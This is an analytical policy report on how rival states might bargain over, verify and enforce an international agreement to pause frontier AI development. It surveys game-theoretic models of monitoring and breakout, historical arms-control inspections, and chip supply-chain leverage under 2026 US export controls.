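The outcome is different if the leader could gain a lasting advantage by racing now. Suppose cooperation is worth 100 points over ten years. An immediate race would give the leader 70 and the follower 10, and waste the other 20. After a year of restraint, the follower will have its own chips, and racing would then bring it 5 points a year, or 45 over the remaining nine years. It won't accept less than that to keep cooperating, so the leader can count on at most 55 from restraint. Since racing immediately would bring it 70, the leader races. Both sides would have done better if the follower had given the leader 80 and kept 20.

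Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when

rise in what the growing side can secure alone > total − what both sides can secure alone now

In the example, the follower's total rises by 35, from 10 to 45, while the right-hand side is 100 − 70 − 10 = 20.

A leader that is about to pull further ahead creates the same problem for the follower. Suppose the leader is a year away from AI that greatly speeds up its own research, after which it could secure 9 points a year by racing. It would then insist on 81 points over nine years, leaving the follower no more than 19 to count on. If the follower could secure 30 by acting now, perhaps by sabotaging data centres, it would have a reason to do so. If it could secure only 15, it would stay in the agreement on poor terms. The leader's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would be least credible just before the leader built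 it.

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested this kind of bargaining in a laboratory. Pairs of people divided a resource over repeated rounds, knowing that their relative strength would change. If one rejected an offer, both paid a cost and a lottery gave everything to one of them. These costly lotteries became more common when Tingley raised the chance that the game would continue, particularly among players with some experience. Governments can commit themselves in more ways than laboratory players can, but the result makes it less safe to assume that a long shared future will lead rivals to agree.

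One remedy is to slow the shift. If the follower's strength grew by only half a point a year, it would reach 5 points in year nine instead of year two. Its best threat would be to leave in year five and collect 3 points a year for six years, so it could insist on 18 points. The leader could then keep up to 82, more than the 70 it would get from racing. Limits on how fast each side adds chips might have this effect, but the follower would have to delay building the industry that would improve its terms. It would probably want chips or voting rights in return, and it might suspect that the leader's real aim was a permanent lead.

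An agreement can also shift the balance of power itself. In Belfield's scheme, states that accept regulation are allowed to import chips, which would strengthen their position in the next negotiation. Powell, building on an earlier model by Fearon, finds that such concessions needn't lead to conflict if each one changes the balance only a little. If fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, it becomes certain only if a single concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.8). An exporter could therefore reduce the danger by delivering chips in small batches.

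Review clauses that adjust the terms by a formula let a rising follower get better terms without threatening to leave. The leader will want a cap on how much the terms can change at each review, and it has to believe the follower will respect that cap once the follower is stronger. Both sides will also argue over the formula. One based on installed chips favors a country that buys chips abroad, while one based on chip production favors a country with its own factories.

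Powell adds that a state may abandon even a stable standoff because it costs too much to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying permanently ready for nuclear war "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A pause in which both sides kept huge data centres ready to restart could create a milder version of this problem. The two sides could dismantle some of the data centres, but the side with fewer spare chips would worry more about being caught unprepared.

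### Inspections that expose too much

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, yet states hardly ever limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse limits because inspectors would see too much. An inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors look anywhere.

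In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must be good enough to make cheating risky but must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, such a level would always exist, however tempting it was to cheat. The basic model has one state that arms and one that monitors, but they show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both can arm.

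With AI, the inspecting side might copy what it sees. The earlier example of leaked know-how counted the leak as a loss to the leader, but a leak also gives the follower more reason to walk away and race. Suppose the follower would get 1 point outside the agreement with no leaks, and each 10 percentage points of detection probability leaks enough know-how to add 0.8 points. At a 60% chance of detection, the follower could get 5.8 points by leaving. An agreement worth 10 points in total could give the follower that much and still leave 4.2 for the leader, just above the 4 it can get alone. At 70%, the follower would need 6.6, which leaves the leader only 3.4. If the follower won't trust the leader without at least a 70% chance of catching it cheating, there is no deal that both would keep.

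Between the world wars, governments negotiated limits on battleships but not on aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors because its navy feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which would also have shown France how little Britain's promise of protection was worth.

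Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. That office had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so it made sense to inspect it. But Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors out, because the United States was helping his opponents and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

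Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they study, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't show that fear of inspections caused all the spending. Governments have other reasons to reject a deal. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that they also negotiate to gain an advantage, as the Nixon administration partly did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state that wants superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through an agreement. That is true only if the other side accepts inferiority, which brings back the problem of holding out.

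Compute resembles battleships in that a large data centre is hard to hide, and aircraft in that the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. The owner's most valuable secrets may also be in the same building. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrict a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention a drastic solution for the 1930s, banning all motor vehicles so that nobody had to tell military ones from civilian ones. The draft treaty's rule that owners must power down chips when inspectors can't check them follows a similar logic. It protects secrets, but countries whose businesses rely heavily on AI would lose the most from it.

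### Giving inspectors less to see

American and Soviet negotiators solved a version of this problem in the 1980s, in talks on medium-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anytime, anywhere, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories either. In the second round it proposed access to one Soviet production plant, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but they judged this risk acceptable and signed the treaty in 1987.

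Better equipment was part of the reason, but Soviet leaders had also concluded that their military opposed inspections largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. By then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. This fits the argument, in New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty after a change of leadership can make arms control possible.

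A program that reports only "pass" or "fail" would work for training runs roughly as the exit sensor did for missiles. The two sides would still have to choose what the program checks and which buildings it covers. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this arrangement, arguing that it was probably the most monitoring Iran could safely accept. Exempting military data centres would be a similar compromise.

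A neutral agency could in principle see everything and report only whether each state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report violations. They would also have to trust it to keep spies out, and the CIA's success in Iraq shows how difficult that is. States with strong intelligence services have less to fear from such an agency, because they are better at protecting themselves and more likely to be the ones doing the spying.

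Satellites avoid the problem altogether, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with the success of SALT I after similar talks failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman also expect open societies to reach agreements more easily, since outsiders can already learn a lot about them. During the Cold War, the United States believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections that the Soviet Union resisted. Under identical inspections, inspectors learn more about a closed country than about an open one, so the closed country may ask for better terms elsewhere in return.

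## What do models of an AI agreement say when one side is ahead?

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a state's incentives to join an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap between the leading state and the next one. Several formal models of an AI agreement or moratorium differ on which side is harder to persuade, mostly because they assume different kinds of agreement. The follower has more reason to refuse or cheat if a pause preserves the leader's advantage, while the leader has more reason to do so if the agreement puts both sides on an equal footing.

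### A pause that both sides pay to monitor

In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme if there were one. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each loses 27 × m points because of the inspections, then decides whether to pause or attempt a breakout (a secret advance). A country that learns of the other's breakout in time can restart its own programme, which puts both back in the race.

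The payoffs depend on assumed values. Survival is worth 1 point to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. Each country expects half of that control in a race and keeps half during a pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
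|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Its breakout succeeds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other does not advance, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if neither advanced. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

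Monitoring helps because a country that is caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable, since the country that has been waiting would also rather race and get 1.0 than keep waiting and get 0.6. If the response window (the time in which it can still answer a breakout) is w months, the chance of a discovery within it is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

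m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383

Gan's ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. At the start of the pause the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so m must be at least 0.383/12 ≈ 0.032. This is the deterrence floor. There is also a ceiling, because neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains from cooperating:

m ≤ (2.5 − 1.0)/27 ≈ 0.056

An agreement can hold when the floor, the least monitoring that deters cheating, is no higher than the ceiling, the most monitoring that cooperation is worth. The two are equal when a country has 0.383/0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months to respond, which Gan calls the critical window. With less time, deterring cheating would take more monitoring than cooperation is worth.

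Deterrence is a low standard in this model. At the floor, inspectors would take an average of 31 months to find a secret programme, and a breakout would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the ceiling, the most that both countries would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to 10% would require m ≈ 0.19, more than three times the ceiling. So a voluntary agreement of this kind might satisfy a government that trusts its rival to weigh the odds as the model does, but not one that wants to be fairly sure of catching a cheat.

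### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress through its own research and through ideas that spread from the leader. The spread of ideas closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. It accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but its contribution shrinks as the follower gets closer, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

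During a pause the gap stays the same, but both countries' stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. If the follower secretly resumed its own research, it would therefore start at twice its pre-pause speed after a one-year pause and at four times its pre-pause speed after a two-year pause.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
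|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, each country would do better by racing than by paying for enough inspections. Plan A's pause would last five years, which is more than three times as long as 18.9 months.

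How long the agreement can hold depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If inspections cost half as much, it can hold through month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in the example. If they cost twice as much, it can't hold even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement can hold only until month 10.9. Compute doubling every three months instead of every six would have the same effect. In this model, an agreement that also stopped the growth of the follower's chip stock would remove the time limit.

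Both countries could also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it. Gan estimates from simulations that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. Cooperation would then be worth 2.6 points and could last through month 25.5.

More fear of AI doesn't always make the agreement last longer. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses for the physical side of the model, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, the threat becomes believable, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version with a 28% risk of catastrophe from a race, cooperation is worth so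 little that the agreement can hold only until month 0.1.

A more basic doubt is whether such a breakout would be decisive. Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower overtakes it. But in the same simulation, even if the follower broke out on the first day and met no response for three years, the leader would restart on schedule and be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The model therefore fits a world in which a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because a country could use it to attack.

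### When the leader expects to win more

In the main example, each country expects half the strategic control if they race. A country that starts ahead would probably expect more, so Gan also varies the leader's share.

| Leader's share of control in a race | Critical window | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.39 months | 25.7 |
| 0.50 | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| 0.55 | 8.94 months | 10.8 |
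| 0.60 | 11.15 months | 2.9 |

In this model, a stronger leader has more reason to stay in the agreement, because the pause preserves its larger share and removes much of the risk. At a share of 0.60, the leader gains 1.62 points from cooperating and the follower gains 1.38. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to the follower, while the pause now gives it only 2.14, so its temptation ξ rises from 0.38 to 0.57. Deterring the follower therefore takes more monitoring, but the follower is willing to accept less.

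A wide lead also gives the leader more time, which is an advantage. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind in ability, would catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement between them could begin unless monitoring became cheaper. A wider lead lengthens the time before the follower catches up, but if it also gives the leader a larger share of control in a race, the agreement needs more time too. Gan doesn't connect the two, so the model doesn't show which effect is stronger.

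The two countries in Gan's game have little to bargain over, because both pay the same amount for monitoring and neither can pay the other. The leader makes the proposal but gains no advantage from doing so, because both countries want the cheapest level of monitoring that works.

A different division could make the agreement last longer. Gan doesn't calculate the following case, but it needs only Gan's formulas. Suppose the leader's share is 0.60 and the countries pay for monitoring in proportion to their gains, so that the leader pays 54% and the follower 46%. Inspections still cost 54 × m in total, and the countries gain 1.62 + 1.38 = 3.00 points between them. The ceiling on m rises from 1.38/27 ≈ 0.051 to 3.00/54 ≈ 0.056, and the critical window becomes

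0.570 ÷ 0.0556 ≈ 10.26 months

The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at about month 6, so the agreement can last roughly twice as long as it could with equal payments (2.9 months).

Paying the follower to keep the pause would help more. Suppose the two countries split the monitoring costs equally again, but the leader gives the follower 0.12 points at the end if both have kept the pause. Each country then gains 1.50. The follower would lose the payment by cheating, so its temptation falls to ln(2.44/1.50) ≈ 0.49 and the critical window falls to about 8.8 months. The agreement can then hold until between months 11 and 12. The leader gives up less than a tenth of its gain for an agreement that can last about four times as long. However, the follower has to trust the leader to pay, and Powell's work on shifting power gives reasons to doubt promises that come due later.

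### When a likely winner would join

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of the FlexHEG, the secure processor described earlier, consider an agreement that is equal by assumption. Cooperation preserves the present balance of power and is worth 1 to each side. If the agreement collapses, one side eventually wins the race and the other gets nothing. A catastrophe also leaves both with nothing. A state prefers to cooperate if

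value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning < 1

Aarne and Petrie think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth no more than 1.5 times as much as cooperating, and that a race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With exactly those values, a state cooperates if its chance of winning is below 0.74. They designed the formula for states deciding whether to break an existing agreement, but also apply it to joining one. When states are deciding whether to join, the leader is the side that might refuse, because it has the better chance of winning.

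They argue that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join under plausible assumptions. With the values above, it would slightly prefer to race, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for cooperating. It would join if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if winning was worth less than about 1.39. If winning was worth twice as much as cooperating, the chance of catastrophe would have to be above 37.5%. So the claim holds for a leader that is fairly worried about AI or values winning only a little more than cooperating, but a small change in either could reverse the result.

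The follower can also improve the leader's terms. Racing would be worth only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the follower, so it could give up as much as 0.73 without being worse off than if it raced. The leader needs only 0.08 more. If the two can transfer value freely, any agreement that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 is better for both than racing. They would still have to bargain over the leader's share within that range, and a leader that knew how weak the follower's position was would probably not accept 1.08.

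Aarne and Petrie assume that losing to a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe, which they acknowledge makes cooperation look too attractive. If losing is instead worth 0.3, racing is worth about 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the follower. The leader then asks for slightly more, and the most the follower would give up falls from 0.73 to 0.51. A follower that thinks defeat would be tolerable can therefore bargain from a stronger position.

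The paper describes two kinds of promise that leaders and followers would value differently, though it doesn't list what the follower might concede. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, the leader gives up or shares its advantage, for instance by letting other states use its models. It could also accept a mutual veto, in which each bloc can disable much of the others' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. They think it would mainly give lagging states leverage to ask for a slowdown or a share of the technology.

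Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps developing AI but assures other states that it won't use AI against them. For example, it might promise not to build missile defences that would make their nuclear weapons useless. Leading states would much prefer this, so accepting it would be a large and risky concession by the follower. Nobody today can list every technology that might threaten a nuclear deterrent, and by the time a new one appeared, the follower could be too far behind to demand protection from it. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that lagging states may push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

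How the chips enforce the agreement would affect a cheating state's chance of winning. If the chips only report violations, the other side can respond as soon as it sees one, which limits the cheater's head start. The chips could instead block forbidden work, under rules that no single state could change. Breaking out of the agreement would then be harder, but a state that found a flaw in the chips might race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. The side with weaker hackers would therefore have good reason to prefer chips that only report violations.

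### A follower with little to lose

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In its model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, with terrible results for everyone. A state that pauses moves more slowly but runs no such risk, and it can still reach superintelligence first.

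A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control measured on the same scale. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. Another number, σ, measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, even a modest lead makes victory likely. If the leader pauses, the follower will pause too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (leader's chance of winning) − 1

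The leader's condition is the same except that it uses the follower's chance of winning. Similar formulas apply to pausing when the other side races. The size of a lead is expressed as the leader's chance of winning if both sides choose the same policy. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give the following thresholds for C at three sizes of lead.

| Decision | 50% (no lead) | 73% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
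| Leader pauses if the follower pauses | 1.6 | 0.4 | Always |
| Leader pauses even if the follower races | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Follower pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Follower pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. When the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause, it has little reason to take risks. The follower then has only a 12% chance, but it can raise this to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If losing control would be 2.5 times as bad as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

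When states are evenly matched and C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. They need assurance about each other's plans, which monitoring could provide. Monitoring alone wouldn't solve Subversion, because the leader could see the follower racing and still prefer to pause.

A credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would make an agreement easier to reach by improving the loser's outcome. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser of a safe race keeps 0.3 points, the follower's threshold at the largest lead drops from 3.6 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about the technology makes a pause more attractive, since neither side can count on winning.

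They argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatories, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government would put the cost above 3.6 or even 1.6. President Trump's rejection of international regulation in 2026 also suggests the trend is less steady than they describe.

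### What the agreement does to the lead

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that choose at the same time with the same information. In the model, cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived downsides of rushing outweigh the benefits of being first. Neither country is ahead, so there is no stronger side that could demand better terms.

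| Model | What the agreement does | Side that is harder to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Gan | Preserves each side's share of control | Follower |
| Aarne and Petrie | Gives both sides equal value | Leader |
| Roussel and colleagues | Slows both sides, with the leader still likelier to win | Follower |
| Abraham and colleagues | Restrains two identical countries | Neither |

These results can be reconciled. A negotiator could start with terms that preserve the lead and add benefits for the follower, or start with equal terms and add benefits for the leader. Either way, the agreement would fall somewhere between preserving the lead and full equality. None of the models predicts where, because none has the sides trade offers over how to divide the gains.

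There is also disagreement over whether states would be tempted to cheat in the first place. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the ordering of payoffs that Gan assumes. If a secret project is likely enough to end in disaster, a country does better by pausing as long as the other side pauses. The temptation disappears once the chance of disaster exceeds

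value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of disaster)

The dividing line is a 10% chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal in size. Above the line, each state mainly needs assurance that the other will pause, and an agreement wouldn't strictly need penalties.

Gan's model has a similar threshold, at 34%. If the chance of catastrophe is higher than that, a successful breakout is worth less than 2.5. Gan assumes a 20% chance. The threshold is higher than 10% because catastrophe in Gan's model takes away what a country has but adds no further harm. The disagreement is therefore largely about how leaders would weigh disaster against victory, which nobody has measured. The post concedes that a state favoured to win might prefer a race to a mutual pause if the chance of disaster was low, like the reluctant leader in Aarne and Petrie's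 model.

### Companies, successors and third states

Gan says that no evidence guides the values chosen for survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. So a date such as month 18.9 can't be used to predict how long a treaty would last. The direction of the effects is more useful, because negotiators can act on the knowledge that cheaper inspections help and slow responses hurt without knowing the exact month.

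All four models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. A president might refuse to pay for monitoring that mostly benefits a successor, even though the country would gain.

The models also leave out companies, which buy most of the chips. Gan takes compute growth as given but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. If companies bought fewer chips because they couldn't train larger models, the follower's catch-up time would fall more slowly. If they expected the pause to end on a fixed date, they might stock up beforehand. Finke warns that developers could use the last months of a fixed-term agreement to prepare for faster development, and that negotiators might have to extend the limits to cover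 those preparations.

None of the models includes a third state. Finke considers an agreement among China and NATO members, and imagines that an outsider gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, so they could stay ahead of the outsider. That is fairly short, since only about 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods.

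In Gan's game, a country can refuse the agreement, keep it or cheat, but it can't leave openly. Open withdrawal would be less dangerous than a breakout, because the other side would know at once and could restart its own programme. With only two countries, a follower would have no reason to withdraw, because it would return to the race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. If a third state was catching up, staying in the pause might be worth less than 1.0 to both members, and the agreement could end without anyone cheating.

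## Which states have leverage over computing power, and how long will it last?

The models in the previous section take each country's supply of chips as given, but a few governments can cut off another country's supply. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this kind of power weaponised interdependence in a 2019 article. Trade, finance and communications run through networks, many of which grow around a few hubs because newcomers gain most by connecting where others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut other countries out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their cases is SWIFT, a Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records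 to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

A government that controls the supply of chips can demand to know who uses them and refuse to supply anyone who won't answer. How much it can demand depends on whether buyers can get chips elsewhere.

### The chip supply chain, stage by stage

American companies design most AI chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia supplied over 60% of it, and Google and Amazon much of the rest. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, has a small but growing share. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best current chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

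Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. The Netherlands controls this stage because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines. Japanese and American firms make much of the other advanced equipment. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's best machines, so they use an older type and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the best machines until after 2030.

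Fabrication depends on TSMC in Taiwan, whose process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. The best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading chip factory, fits 113 million. An Ascend chip made at SMIC for Huawei also takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished product, compared with about three months for similar work at TSMC, according to bank estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

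The tightest constraint on China now is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this market, ahead of the American firm Micron. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million AI chips this year, but only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The others rely on slower memory, old stockpiles or smuggled parts.

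Most finished chips go to data centres in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, while the European Union hosts less than 5%. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

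China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) conclude in *The Compute Coalition* that China has more than enough power for every chip it can plausibly make, so extra power stations would add little to its AI compute for now. In the United States, chips are plentiful, but a lack of power often delays projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

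### Who can deny what to whom

The United States has the broadest leverage because it controls chip design and claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. It used this authority in October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist some of the rules.

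Those two countries, along with Taiwan and South Korea, could in principle withhold machines, chips or memory from anyone, including American companies. Doing so would hurt them badly, since their firms rely on American customers and technology and most of their governments rely on American protection. More realistically, they could ask for something in return for enforcing American rules. If South Korea stopped enforcing limits on memory, for example, China's tightest constraint would loosen at once, so South Korea can reasonably claim a say in how any monitoring regime tracks memory.

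A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island would stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Both superpowers would suffer, but Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, which should make Beijing cautious. *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that China might act against Taiwan anyway if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI.

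China's main counterweight is its dominance in processing critical minerals, the metals and rare earths that go into chips, motors and weapons. By May 2025 it had retaliated against American controls by, among other things, banning exports of some of these minerals, and some electric car makers had to stop production. New mines and refineries take years to build. Mineral bans can't give China the chips it lacks, but they hurt industries that have nothing to do with AI, which gives many foreign companies a reason to lobby for a settlement.

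The Gulf states have energy, money and governments that can approve projects quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to build in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They compare hosting compute to membership of OPEC, the oil producers' group, where even a country with a small share of world supply can do harm by withdrawing it. The comparison seems to overstate the Gulf's leverage, because an oil state owns its oil, whereas a Gulf data centre runs on American chips that need an American licence. Gulf data centres are also exposed to attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, and the cost of war insurance rose nineteenfold by one estimate. The Gulf states can still bargain by threatening to work with China instead, though China has few chips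 to spare.

### American controls in late 2026

The United States allows some chip sales to China while restricting China's use of chips abroad. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. By 11 May, it had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

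An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same top arithmetic speed, so these approvals cover roughly as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. But Chinese companies may not receive the chips they are approved to buy. Nvidia described its shipments as limited, and in November it stopped them altogether. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in the policy.

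A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in another country. It requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed in American export law. *BIS Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, by The Vanguard USA, equates this to about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore allows small training runs but makes frontier runs impractical. A company could not get around the limit for a large training run by renting just under it from several data centres, because the run would have to share work between them and the rule adds together data centres that share work.

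The rule also shows how export controls can create a monitoring system without a treaty. Data centres must check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, and exporters must keep records of those checks. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign, which the exporter must resolve before shipping anything. Chips already abroad are covered if their use changes. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which had no vote on the rule, now need licences for most advanced chips too, because American officials think buyers there may pass them on.

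Nobody can be sure how long US leverage over computing power will last. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and it had asked Congress for a new law to change this. Congress hasn't passed one, so a court might find that the department has exceeded its authority. The government is also divided. The department's own announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule restricting remote access, and Bessent has publicly blamed the Commerce Department for letting chips reach China. A foreign government that accepted monitoring in return for chips would have reason to wonder whether later officials or judges would uphold the arrangement.

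### How far ahead is the United States?

The American lead in chips is large by every measure. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* measures the performance of known clusters of AI chips, while the institute's newer estimate uses customs data to estimate which countries the chips end up in.

| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | Epoch AI |
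| Performance of known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% of world total | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Leading designer's output in 2026, in H100-equivalents | Nvidia: 23 million | Huawei: 880,000 | Epoch AI |
| Electricity generated, 2023 | 4,300 TWh | 9,500 TWh | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

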